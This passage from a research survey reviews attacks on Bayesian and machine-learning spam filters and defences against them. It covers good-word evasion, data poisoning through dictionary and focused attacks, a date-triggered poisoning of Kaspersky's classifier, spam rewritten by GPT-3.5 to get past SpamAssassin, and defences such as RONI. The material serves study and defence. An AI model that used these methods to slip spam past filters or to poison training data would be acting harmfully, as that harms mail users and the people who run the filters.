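Lowd and Meek first considered a spammer who gets no information from the filter and has to guess. The simplest approach is to pick words at random from a dictionary. They call this a "dictionary attack", a name that later writers use for an attack on the training data. The second is to pick the most common words in ordinary English. The third is to pick words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam, which anyone can collect. Lowd and Meek used a public spam archive from April 2004 and four sources of ordinary text, including Reuters news stories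 from 1987 and 1992 posts to USENET discussion groups. They used the average weight of the words in each list to estimate how many words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | makes it worse | makes it worse |
| Commonest words in ordinary text | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
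| More frequent in Reuters news than in spam | 112 | 735 |
| More frequent in written English than in spam | 133 | 305 |
| More frequent in spoken English than in spam | 159 | 256 |
| More frequent on USENET than in spam | 257 | 149 |

Adding random words to a message made it look more like spam. Adding 132 of them would have doubled the margin by which Naive Bayes blocked the median spam message. Lowd and Meek cite a likely reason from John Graham-Cumming, who wrote POPFile. Most e-mail was spam, and much of it already contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to have come from a spammer than from a friend.

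Common words worked, but a spammer would have needed around a thousand or more of them. The third method needed only 112 words because it imitates Naive Bayes, using public text in place of private mail. A spammer who had the filter's own training data could calculate the filter's weights exactly, but even 17-year-old news stories were a good enough substitute.

The words the spammer found this way had, on average, about one-fifteenth the weight of the Naive Bayes filter's strongest ham word, and the spammer made up for that by using more of them. On the rescaled measure, the strongest ham word had a weight of −0.133, while 112 words that add up to −1 have an average weight of about −0.009.

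The choice of source text mattered more against the maximum entropy filter. The Reuters list was the best of the four against Naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, and a spammer with no feedback would not know which list to use. Any of the four lists would have beaten Naive Bayes with fewer than 300 words.

### Learning from the filter's verdicts

A spammer who has an account behind the same filter can send test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek showed that spammers can quickly find the good words this way, because the filter adds up a separate score for each word.

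Adding one word to a message rarely changes the filter's verdict, so a spammer who wants to test words first needs a message close to the threshold. To find one, the spammer turns a legitimate message into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word and only one passes, so both usually lie near the threshold. The spammer then adds a candidate word to the blocked version. If the message now passes, the word counts as evidence of legitimate mail and will help other advertisements pass too.

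The shorter search stops when it has found enough good words. The longer search also ranks them by testing them with spam words of different strengths, and keeps the strongest. Lowd and Meek ran each search 100 times against each filter, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages were needed to find them.

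| Method | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Shorter search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Longer search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Once the spammer could test words, the more accurate filter was easier to defeat than Naive Bayes because it gives some words much larger weights. Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights. Each search then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter remained more vulnerable than Naive Bayes.

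Whether the test messages are worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 to get 10 million messages past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A personal filter protects only one account, so by this reasoning Graham was right that personal filters are hard to attack, though the main obstacle is the effort of learning each recipient's words. That obstacle doesn't protect a shared filter like the one in the Hotmail experiment.

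### Tests on POPFile, SpamBayes and CRM114

Vendors at the time disagreed about whether adding legitimate-looking words to spam would get it past a Bayesian filter. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that their opinions matched the kind of filter they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds, warned that the added words would work. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that such tricks had little effect.

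Graham-Cumming tried two attacks on POPFile and presented them at a conference at MIT in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, each message also contained a web bug, a remote image that tells the sender when someone opens the message. He trained a second Bayesian filter on which random words were in the messages that got through. After he had sent 10,000 messages to a single user, this filter had identified a small set of words that could get spam through.

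Graham-Cumming judged this attack effective but impractical, and a mail program can stop it by not loading remote images. It was also much less efficient than the searches of Lowd and Meek. If the filter blocks nearly every message with random words, the spammer learns little from each test. The spammer learns more by starting with a message close to the threshold.

Random words did better in another experiment from the same year. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 words to one very short spam message offering to remove spyware and containing a link. They made 1,000 versions at each length, first with words from a dictionary and then with common English words, excluding spammy ones. They trained SpamBayes and CRM114 on 3,000 spam messages from one public collection and 3,000 ham messages from another.

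CRM114 blocked every version. Common words even raised its spam score, perhaps because some of them happened to form sequences that the filter had learned from spam. The results for SpamBayes, out of 1,000 versions at each length, were very different:

| Words added | Random words: spam | Unsure | Ham | Common words: spam | Unsure | Ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
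| 25 | 937 | 63 | 0 | 772 | 228 | 0 |
| 50 | 484 | 516 | 0 | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 22 | 978 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

With 50 common words added, SpamBayes rated nearly all versions of the message "unsure" and passed none as ham. The spammer needed about 100 words to get the message through, although Graham-Cumming later summarised the result as needing only 50.

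Wittel and Wu also added the original spyware message to the training data, in case SpamBayes had failed only because it had not been trained on it. This helped a little. With 100 common words added, 735 versions passed as ham instead of 943.

Wittel and Wu knew of the POPFile result and were surprised that random words succeeded. They suggested that the training mail or the scoring methods might explain the difference. The Hotmail experiment supports the training mail explanation, since random words indicated spam there only because of what spammers had been sending. If the ham in a collection is longer and more varied than the spam, a rare word is more likely to have appeared in ham, and adding random words will help the spammer.

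Graham-Cumming also reported the objection that the test messages had minimal headers. Most Bayesian filters take many tokens from the headers, such as the route a message took or the program that sent it, and adding words to the body does not remove them. A spam message of about a dozen words with hardly any headers gives the filter little evidence to weigh against 100 ham words. Wittel and Wu also used only one message, and called for a larger test themselves. Their experiment shows that SpamBayes could fail in this way, but the number of words it took is a poor guide to how many a spammer would have needed to add to a message with complete headers.

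It is also only a partial test of Graham's reply, because the ham in the training set did not come from one person's mailbox. None of these experiments tested common words against a large number of personal filters. Together with the POPFile users' word lists, the experiments make it likely that a spammer could get past a filter without knowing the words particular to its user's mail, at least if the filter counts many weak words. Graham's own filter was better protected against such padding because it counted only fifteen words in each message.

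### Retraining as a defence

Lowd and Meek considered several defenses against good word attacks and found fault with most of them. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the words in plausible paragraphs. The filter could also give inconsistent verdicts so that spammers learn less from test messages, but they can repeat each test and average the results, and the deliberate mistakes also harm ordinary users.

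Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. If spammers keep using the same good words, retraining on their messages makes those words weaker evidence of ham. Suppose a word has occurred 200 times in ham and 20 times in spam, with equal totals in the two classes, so that it is ten times as common in ham. Once another 180 spam messages have used it, the counts are equal, and the word no longer helps the spammer much.

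To test the attack on retrained filters, Lowd and Meek split their 10,000 test messages in half. They padded the spam in the first half with words from a list of 1,000 that one of the searches had found. They added words one at a time until the message passed, or kept the original message if 100 words were not enough. They then retrained the filters with this half included and tried the same kind of attack on the second half.

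| Filter | Word list | Change in blocked spam, before retraining | Change in blocked spam, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | shorter search | −62.5% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | longer search | −87.2% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy | shorter search | −99.8% | +0.3% |
| Maximum entropy | longer search | −99.9% | −0.15% |

After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had blocked unpadded spam before retraining. They also blocked slightly more unpadded spam than before.

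The result is encouraging, but the experiment favoured the filter in several ways. The padding in both halves came from the same list, so the filter had already been retrained on the words used to test it. A spammer who could still send test messages might repeat the shorter search with about 3,000 more, but Lowd and Meek did not test this. They wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that a filter could be retrained faster than spammers could find new lists.

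The 5,000 new messages added for retraining made up only 1% of the training data, too few to change the counts of common words much, so Lowd and Meek duplicated them. They tried between one and 100 copies and kept the number that gave the best results on test data with and without padding. Someone running a filter can't know the best number in advance. Retraining also requires correctly labeled messages, and a padded message that reaches the inbox is labeled as spam only if the recipient reports it.

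Lowd and Meek called the study preliminary. It gives overall rates but does not show what happens to legitimate messages that depend on certain words to pass the filter once spammers have used those words too. Wittel and Wu had already suggested investigating this effect on false positives, and an attacker can cause it deliberately.

### Taking the bad words out

Good word attacks leave the sales pitch unchanged and outweigh it by adding words common in legitimate mail. A spammer can also lower the score by removing or replacing the words that point to spam. Because the filter adds up a score for each word, either method can substitute for the other up to a point. In the small filter, removing "prize" from "free prize today" lowers the spam score about as much as adding "meeting".

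Removing spam words can lower the odds that a message is spam only so far. Once none remain, the odds are 1 with equal priors, which is low enough to pass a cautious threshold such as 9 or 999 but is not evidence that the message is legitimate. Adding words typical of ham has no such limit, but removal requires no knowledge of the recipient's ham, because the words that identify spam are much the same in everybody's mail.

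Graham thought spammers' only remaining option was to change their vocabulary. He did not expect disguised spellings to work for long, because a filter soon learns that "Freee" occurs in spam and never in legitimate mail. Words broken up by spaces or punctuation leave fragments such as "ke" and "th", which are also rare in legitimate mail. He thought that changing vocabulary would ruin some businesses, since it is hard to sell a mortgage without the words "mortgage", "rate" or "borrow", but that others would find it easy. Dating sites, for example, already sent messages that looked statistically like a note from a real person. He predicted that future spam would consist of a line of harmless text and a link, so filters would have to rely on the link and the headers.

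In 2007, Karlberger and colleagues proposed automating such changes with a program that replaces suspicious words with synonyms that have lower spam probabilities. They pointed out that this works against many recipients only if their filters give similar probabilities to the same words. This is the opposite of the condition in Graham's reply, and it is much easier to meet for spam words.

Finding a synonym that the filter treats differently can be hard, because a close substitute for a spam word may also be common in spam if other spammers have already used it. If "reward" has nearly the same weight as "prize", replacing one with the other barely changes the message's score.

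### Spam rewritten by a language model

A language model can rewrite whole sentences, removing spam words and adding ordinary ones at the same time. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase old spam to sound less like spam. They reported that SpamAssassin then let up to 73.7% of it through. When they instead replaced individual words, using a list of more than 750 typical spam terms, at most 0.4% of the messages passed.

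The 73.7% comes from a small and unusual group of messages. Josten and Weis began with 2,399 spam messages from SpamAssassin's public collection, which is about 20 years old. They made one version with nearly all the original headers and another with only a few basic ones, so that SpamAssassin's verdict would depend mainly on the text. They then kept only the messages that SpamAssassin caught before any rewriting.

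| | Original headers | Minimal headers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam sent before rewriting | 2,361 | 2,091 |
| Caught by SpamAssassin | 1,457 | 189 |
| Rewritten and sent again | 1,135 | 137 |
| Passed after rewriting | 107 (9.4%) | 101 (73.7%) |
| Passed after word replacement | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 |

With minimal headers, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam before the language model changed it. The 73.7% refers to 101 of the remaining messages. Josten and Weis also give a total of 95.8% for minimal headers, but 1,902 of the 2,003 messages in that total had passed the filter unchanged.

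The language model also refused 44 of 181 requests in the group with minimal headers and 262 of 1,401 in the other. Counting these refusals as failures lowers the success rates to about 56% and 8%. GPT-4o, a newer model at the time, refused nearly 95% of the same requests.

The figure for messages with their original headers is closer to ordinary use, because real mail collects header lines on its way to the recipient. The objection to Wittel and Wu's messages matters because removing most of the headers raised the share of spam that SpamAssassin missed from 38% to 91%, even when the spam had not been rewritten. Rewriting the messages that kept their headers changed the miss rate by less.

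Despite the study's title, Naive Bayes probably had little or no part in these results. By default, SpamAssassin blocks a message when its total score reaches 5 points. The Bayesian learner adds nothing to that total until it has been trained on at least 200 spam and 200 ham messages, according to SpamAssassin's help page *Bayes doesn't seem to be working for me!* The rule still applied in October 2025, when a mail server administrator described running into it on a mailing list (Godec (2025), in *No more BAYES hits after upgrades*). Josten and Weis used the default configuration and do not mention training the learner. If it was untrained, it contributed no points to any message, and the rewritten spam got past the handwritten rules and other tests.

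In an older copy of its default settings, SpamAssassin learns automatically from mail with very high or very low scores. The learner could therefore have trained itself during the experiment, perhaps with missed spam as its examples of ham. Josten and Weis don't break down the points, so nobody can calculate the learner's exact share from their figures.

Even a trained Bayesian filter has limited influence in SpamAssassin. In a 2024 copy of the default scores, a Bayesian spam probability above 99.9% adds at most 4.0 points, or 3.7 if network checks are also on. Neither is enough to block a message without points from other tests. A probability below 1% subtracts 1.5 or 1.9 points. Rewriting that moved a message from one end of this range to the other would lower its total by about 5.5 points, enough to get many messages past the filter. The experiment does not show how often that would happen.

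The poor result for word replacement is equally weak evidence about Naive Bayes. Handwritten rules often look for a whole phrase or a layout feature, which may still match after one word changes. A trained Naive Bayes filter would score each new word by its own counts, so synonyms might get past it more often, or less often if spammers already use them.

Later work is consistent with Josten and Weis's findings but does not settle the question. According to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025), Afane and colleagues found that Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin, Proofpoint, support vector machines and logistic regression all detected substantially less phishing after a language model had rephrased it. The paper also cites Pajola and colleagues, who trained classical methods on old collections and found that accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points on mail written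 entirely by a language model. Old training data could explain part of that drop, because the test mail also differed from it in age and subject.

Neither summary gives a separate figure for Naive Bayes. A simple experiment would isolate its weakness by having a filter trained on recent mail score the same messages before and after rewriting, with full headers and no other tests. Toth and colleagues made a similar comparison for two large language models used as classifiers. Rewording made one less accurate and the other slightly more accurate.

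## Attacks through the training mail

An attacker can poison a filter even when every message is labeled correctly. The attacker pads spam with ordinary words, and when a user correctly reports it, the filter adds every word in the message to the spam counts, including the ordinary ones.

In the small filter trained on eight messages, "meeting" points to ham. Suppose another spam message arrives containing only the word "meeting", repeated five times, and the user labels it correctly. The spam count for "meeting" rises from 0 to 5, and the spam total rises from 20 tokens to 25. With smoothing, the likelihood of "meeting" in spam becomes (5 + 1) / (25 + 10) = 6/35, while in ham it stays at 5/30. The table still uses equal priors for spam and ham.

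| Token | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| prize | +1.79 | +1.64 |
| free | +0.92 | +0.76 |
| today | 0 | −0.15 |
| meeting | −1.61 | +0.03 |

A single message has removed the filter's best evidence for ham. The other words lose 0.15 each because they share a denominator, which has grown from 30 to 35. If a colleague's message contains "free", "meeting" and "today" once each, its odds of being spam rise from 0.5 to 1.9. The filter blocks messages at even odds, so it blocks this one.

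### How attack mail gets into the counts

A real filter has learned from thousands of messages, so an attacker has to send more than one. The attacker also needs the filter to train on them, which Nelson and colleagues call the contamination assumption. They limited their imagined attacker to writing the body of each message, not its headers, and to sending messages that the filter always learns as spam.

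A filter that retrains on all incoming mail will train on the attack messages. So will one that trains on mail sorted by hand, because the attack messages are correctly labeled as spam. A filter that trains only on its own mistakes is harder to attack this way, because it must first misclassify the attack message as legitimate.

Repeating one word many times can get a spam message past POPFile, and when the user reclassifies the message as spam, POPFile adds every copy to the word's spam count. Guillion and Graham-Cumming tested this with a short legitimate note whose writer said thanks, promised to look at something next week and wished the reader a nice week-end. POPFile at first classified the note as ham with near certainty. They then sent three spam messages padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", repeated 1,000 times, and POPFile let all three through. After they reclassified the three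 messages as spam, POPFile classified the note as spam too.

The probabilities they published for the verdict after poisoning are identical to those for the drug advertisement in their first experiment. This looks like a copying error, so only the change of verdict is usable. They had also picked the three words to match the note, although they argued that a spammer who sent hundreds of messages could hit on such words by chance. They warned that with 10,000 repetitions, correcting the false positive might no longer repair the counts, but the padding would add more than 58 kilobytes to every message.

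An attacker doesn't need to repeat words if enough spam contains the padding. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, drew words at random from a list of the 1,000 most common in English. They added 100 words to the body and two to the subject line of every spam message in Ling-Spam, in both the training and test mail. Their Naive Bayes filter recorded only whether a word was present. They ran it once with all words and once with only the most informative ones. The last column of the table is calculated from their published rates.

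| Filter and spam | Spam caught | Share of blocked mail that was spam | Ham blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words, ordinary spam | 99.6% | 84.7% | about 87 |
| All words, padded spam | 100% | 67.1% | about 235 |
| Selected words, ordinary spam | 99.6% | 94.5% | about 28 |
| Selected words, padded spam | 100% | 84.5% | about 88 |

The padding roughly tripled the number of legitimate messages that the filter blocked. Nearly all of the 1,000 words occurred in Ling-Spam, and they made up 43% of its text, so almost every legitimate message contained some of them. The padding also made the spam easier to catch, so a spammer gains from this attack only if it makes the filter so unreliable that people switch it off.

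### Sending the whole dictionary

Nelson and colleagues asked what the best possible attack message would be. Suppose the attacker knows, for each word, how likely it is to appear in the victim's next legitimate message. The attacker wants the message a that maximises

expected value of I(m), after the filter has trained on a as spam,

where m is that next legitimate message and I is the final SpamBayes score, which runs from 0 for ham to 1 for spam. Adding a word to the attack raises that word's own score and leaves the score of every other word unchanged. Raising any word's score can never lower I. An extra word therefore cannot hurt the attack and may help it, so the best message contains every word that the victim might receive. Nobody can write that message, but a dictionary is a fair approximation, and this gives the dictionary attack its name.

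The argument depends on SpamBayes counting messages rather than tokens. An attack message of 90,000 words adds one to the count of each word it contains, just as a ten-word message would. In a multinomial filter, a longer message also enlarges the denominator that all spam words share, as happened with "prize" and "free", so adding words to the attack weakens the effect of the words already in it.

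To test the attack, Nelson and colleagues took 10,000 messages from the TREC 2005 corpus, half of them spam, and added messages containing one of two word lists. One was an English dictionary of 98,568 words. The other held the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet postings, including slang and common misspellings that dictionaries leave out. Adding 101 messages containing the Usenet list, 1% of the training mail, caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of the ham.

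Such a small share is enough because most words are rare. The 101 attack messages make up about 2% of the spam, so every listed word occurs in at least 2% of spam. Any listed word that occurs in less than 2% of ham becomes evidence for spam. The table applies SpamBayes' formula to four invented words, using the starting values Robinson suggested.

| Ham messages with the word, of 5,000 | Spam messages with the word, of 5,000 | Score before | Score after 101 attack messages |
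|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The attack barely changes the spam scores of very common words. It harms the filter by changing the scores of rarer words on the attacker's list, which can include the names and technical terms that Graham had considered a user's best protection.

In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues reported the effect on smaller collections of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% attack mail. They also simulated the ideal attack, which includes every word in the victim's mail.

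| Attack | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack. In the test with 10,000 messages, Nelson and colleagues note that 204 attack messages with the Usenet list made up 2% of the mail but held 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original messages together. With the English dictionary, they held 7 times as many. An ordinary message in the collection therefore had about 290 tokens, and an attack message was more than 300 times as long.

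### Aiming at one message

An attacker who wants to stop one particular message can send much shorter mail. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack and give the example of a company that wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer. The company sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. The filter learns to associate these words with spam and blocks the bid when it arrives. If the attacker knew the exact text of the bid, the best attack would need only the words in it.

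The researchers simulated partial knowledge of a target message by giving the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word correctly. They picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets, and the attacker sent 300 messages to a filter that had trained on 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter's verdict changed on 60% of the targets.

The size of this attack is uncertain. The paper describes the 300 attack messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of the 5,000 original messages, and 16% would be 800. In a second test, the attacker guessed half the words and sent 100 messages, or 2% of the original mail. The filter then misclassified the target 32% of the time.

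The larger 2010 study supports the main result without relying on the doubtful figure. It used collections of about 1,000 messages, so a 1% attack was only about ten messages, and it averaged the results over 35 attacks.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target labelled ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
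| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The attack can be effective even when the attacker guesses only some of the words in the target message, because the scores of the guessed words rise sharply and those of the missed words fall only slightly. The missed words' scores fall because the attack adds to the total number of spam messages but not to the number containing those words.

Barreno and colleagues also describe the reverse attack, in which the filter learns to treat the words of a future spam campaign as ham. The attacker sends harmless messages that use the words of the planned advertisement in a different order. Their example turns "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same nine different words, so a filter that records only which words are present treats them identically. They did not test this attack, and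 they expected it to be harder for spam containing words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra".

### Diluting the spam words

Attackers can also exploit the shared denominator. In the small filter, the added copies of "meeting" slightly weakened "prize" and "free", and Graham-Cumming built an attack on that side effect alone. If a filter trains on huge numbers of spam messages that contain only meaningless words, every real spam word becomes a smaller share of all spam, so its weight falls and spam starts to get through.

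He trained a Naive Bayes filter on a public collection and tested it on 10,075 of his own messages, 3,417 of them spam. The filter retrained itself on each message, using its own classification as the label. He inserted spam messages at random points, each with a body consisting of one made-up eight-letter word, such as "HLAHEJGE". He gave each of these messages the header of a real spam message so that the filter would always block it and train on it as spam.

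The filter caught 99.80% of the spam without the attack, and just under 97% when the attacker sent 100 one-word messages for every real spam message. The attacker had to send 341,700 messages to get 101 delivered, or about 3,400 for each one delivered. The attack made the filter slightly better at recognising ham, since weaker spam words cause fewer false positives. Deleting rarely seen words from the database or ending the automatic retraining would defeat the attack. Graham-Cumming noted that it would need fewer messages against filters that count tokens, because each message could carry many made-up words.

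### Whether anyone does this

Graham-Cumming concluded in 2006 that poisoning is real, "but either impractical or defeatable". He also used "poisoning" to refer to evasion, and much of the evidence he reviewed concerned spam that slips past a trained filter. His only evidence on attacks that cause false positives came from Stern and colleagues.

Those researchers were doubtful about real attacks. Their experiment padded all the spam, which in practice would require the most active spammers to cooperate. Any spammer who left the padding out would get more mail delivered than the others, so each has a reason to leave the padding to the others. They compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties both lose because each does better by betraying the other. They also expected the attack to work slowly on a filter that had already learned from plenty of clean mail, a protection that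 a new filter would lack.

A 2004 SpamAssassin presentation conceded that the attack by Stern and colleagues works if users train on the padded spam. Nelson and colleagues then removed much of the practical objection by showing that one sender with 101 messages needs no accomplices. Their result makes it hard to call the attack impractical against a filter that trains on whatever it receives and sets no limit on message length.

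The filter developers were interested but not alarmed. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason (2008) observed that the attack closely resembled the one of 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. Mason was well placed to judge, as a SpamAssassin developer and co-author of the earlier study. Still, his remark is one developer's impression, and it is weak evidence about focused attacks, because a company that lost a single bid to one would probably never find out.

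Large mail providers have seen a different kind of poisoning, in which spammers falsely report their own mail as legitimate. This is possible because the filters learn from users' reports. Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, for example, describes Gmail's protection as machine learning "powered by user feedback". In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) call the practice vote gaming. Spammers used bots to control large numbers of compromised webmail accounts and voted "not spam" on the spam those accounts received. The researchers studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. They found that the false votes let the spammers' computers keep sending for longer, and that existing detection methods could not find the accounts responsible.

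Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reported the same tactic against Gmail in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). He wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report massive amounts of spam as "not spam", and he counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He gives no figures for how much spam got through as a result, and Gmail combines a reputation system with several classifiers. His account is therefore evidence that spammers attempt poisoning on a large scale, but not that it has made a Naive Bayes filter fail.

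These reports differ from the laboratory work because dictionary attacks cause false positives, which earn a spammer nothing directly, while false "not spam" reports, a form of label flipping, get spam delivered. False reports require control of many accounts, which a spammer who already sends mail from hijacked accounts will have.

The security company Kaspersky has tried focused attacks on its own working commercial system. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes the company's attack on DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious mail based on technical headers. The network learns from the automatic verdicts of the company's other filters. An attacker can therefore send obvious spam with headers that imitate a rival company's mail, and those filters will label it as spam in the network's training data.

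Once imitations exceeded 5% of the training data, the network tended strongly to quarantine the rival's real messages. With 100 million training messages, this would take more than 5 million imitations, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect. A subtler version put the next model's release date in the fake mail's message identifiers. The network learned to associate that date with spam, and imitations making up 0.1% of the training data were then enough to affect the rival's mail on release day. Neither version changed the network's overall precision or the share of spam it caught, so the usual tests before release would have missed both.

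### Testing each message before learning from it

A program can test whether a new message damages the filter before adding it to the training data. Nelson and colleagues proposed a method they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which trains a filter twice on a small sample of mail, once with the new message and once without it, and compares the two results on other messages whose labels are known. If the new message causes clearly more errors, the program leaves it out of the training data.

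The damage is visible because the training sample is small. In the first version it held only 20 messages, so a single spam message containing the whole dictionary made up a large share of the spam and shifted the scores of thousands of words at once. On a test set of 50 messages, each dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by 4.4. A cut-off between these values separated the two groups perfectly.

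Barreno and colleagues repeated the test with samples of 100 messages and a cut-off based on how much ordinary messages vary. RONI again rejected every dictionary message, along with about 3% of non-attack messages. When there was no attack, these rejections lowered the share of ham that SpamBayes labelled correctly from 97% to 95%, but raised the share for spam from 80% to 87%. Training on some ordinary spam apparently makes the filter less accurate.

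RONI missed most of the messages in focused attacks, rejecting 7% when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target message's words and 25% when the attacker knew them all. In the second case, 21% of the targets reached the inbox, compared with none before RONI was applied. A focused attack harms a message that has not arrived yet, and the test set may contain nothing like it.

The method has other drawbacks. It made training about a hundred times slower in these experiments, though the researchers had not tried to optimise it. It may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which are the most important ones for the filter to learn. Finally, it requires clean, correctly labelled mail to begin with, which a user does not have if the filter has been learning from attack mail since the start.

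### Moving the thresholds and limiting the words

Another defence accepts the poisoned scores and changes where the filter draws its lines. If an attack raises all scores by a similar amount, spam will still score higher than ham, and new thresholds could separate them. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half of the mail and scored the other half. For each possible threshold t they calculated

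g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

and set the boundary between "ham" and "unsure" where g was 0.05, and the boundary between "unsure" and "spam" where it was 0.95. They also tried 0.10 and 0.90.

Under dictionary attacks, the filter then never labelled ham as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack mail made up just 1% of the training data. The attack had probably raised the scores of some ham so much that any threshold high enough to keep ham from being labelled as spam was above the scores of most spam.

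Mason suggested a less demanding measure, limiting how many tokens the filter learns from any one message. With a limit of 5,000, an attacker would need 18 messages to cover the Usenet list once. The attacker would have to send 1,818 messages to put each word in 101 extra spam messages, as in the original attack. But a focused attack would fit easily within the limit.

Stern and colleagues proposed giving more weight to words that a stranger would find harder to guess. The filter would pull the probabilities of common words towards 0.5 and leave those of familiar names and personal interests unchanged. They preferred this to ignoring common words, which in extreme cases would leave nothing in the body of a message to score. They didn't test the idea, and like Graham's reply to good word attacks, it relies on the attacker not knowing which words are personal to the recipient. A competitor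 who knows the names in a bid could attack the words to which the filter gives the most weight.

Providers with many users can limit how much any one person contributes to the training data. Bursztein recommends this, along with comparing each new classifier with its predecessor and testing it on a fixed set of messages that it must classify correctly. Kaspersky's experiment shows that these measures can fail, because attackers can spread their mail over many hijacked computers and a fixed test set goes out of date as mail changes. The company found that a statistical comparison of the old and new models' scores on legitimate mail revealed most of its attacks, but not a version of the date attack that was set to take effect a year later.

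### Giving the attack a model of its own

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, blame the vulnerability on the single list of word probabilities that Naive Bayes keeps for spam. Real spam and attack mail both go into that list, and the filter averages them. They gave spam two lists instead:

P(message | spam) = β₁ × P₁(word 1) × … × P₁(word n) + β₂ × P₂(word 1) × … × P₂(word n)

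Here β₁ and β₂ are the shares of the two kinds of spam and add up to one. Words are independent within each kind but not within spam as a whole, so this model relaxes the independence assumption.

The spam messages that belong to the attack aren't labelled. The program starts the second list from mail that resembles ham, then alternates between estimating how likely each message is to belong to each kind of spam and recalculating both lists from those estimates. It uses a statistical criterion that penalises extra complexity to determine whether the second list is worth keeping. If it keeps the list, it discards whichever kind of spam looks more like ham and filters with the other.

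The researchers tested this on 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages from the TREC 2005 corpus. They generated attack messages by drawing words at random according to their frequency in ham, and made each as long as a real spam message. When the filter first learned from clean mail and the attack arrived later, accuracy stayed at around 90% with up to 100,000 attack messages, and the second list captured almost all of these messages. When the attack was hidden in the original training data, the two-list model did about as well as plain Naive Bayes against weak attacks and far better against strong ones.

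Plain Naive Bayes withstood more attack messages here than SpamBayes had under the dictionary attack. Its accuracy fell rapidly only above 20,000 attack messages, about two and a half times the amount of real spam. But these messages were of normal length, while the 101 Usenet messages that crippled SpamBayes contained about 9 million words, roughly three times as many as in the 10,000 messages they were added to. This suggests that the number of messages is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

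The defence suits the attack it was tested on, in which thousands of messages share one distribution of words that differs clearly from that of real spam. Miller and colleagues did not test it on ten messages aimed at a single bid. They left for later work how to handle attacks that poison both spam and ham, and how to tell an attack from an ordinary change in what spammers write.

### Checking a verdict and finding the cheapest attack

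None of these defences can guarantee that a particular verdict is safe, but such a guarantee can be computed efficiently for a related problem. In *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) consider training data with missing entries. They call a prediction certifiably robust if the classifier would make it no matter how the missing entries were filled in. Checking every way of filling them in is impractical, because the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of missing entries.

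Naive Bayes makes that unnecessary because it counts each feature separately within each class. For each class, let N be its number of examples. For each feature of the message, let E be the number of those examples that share its value and M the number in which the value is missing. The lowest possible result for the class comes from assuming that no missing entry matches the message, and the highest from assuming that all of them do:

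lowest = share of the class × (E₁ / N) × (E₂ / N) × …

highest = share of the class × ((E₁ + M₁) / N) × ((E₂ + M₂) / N) × …

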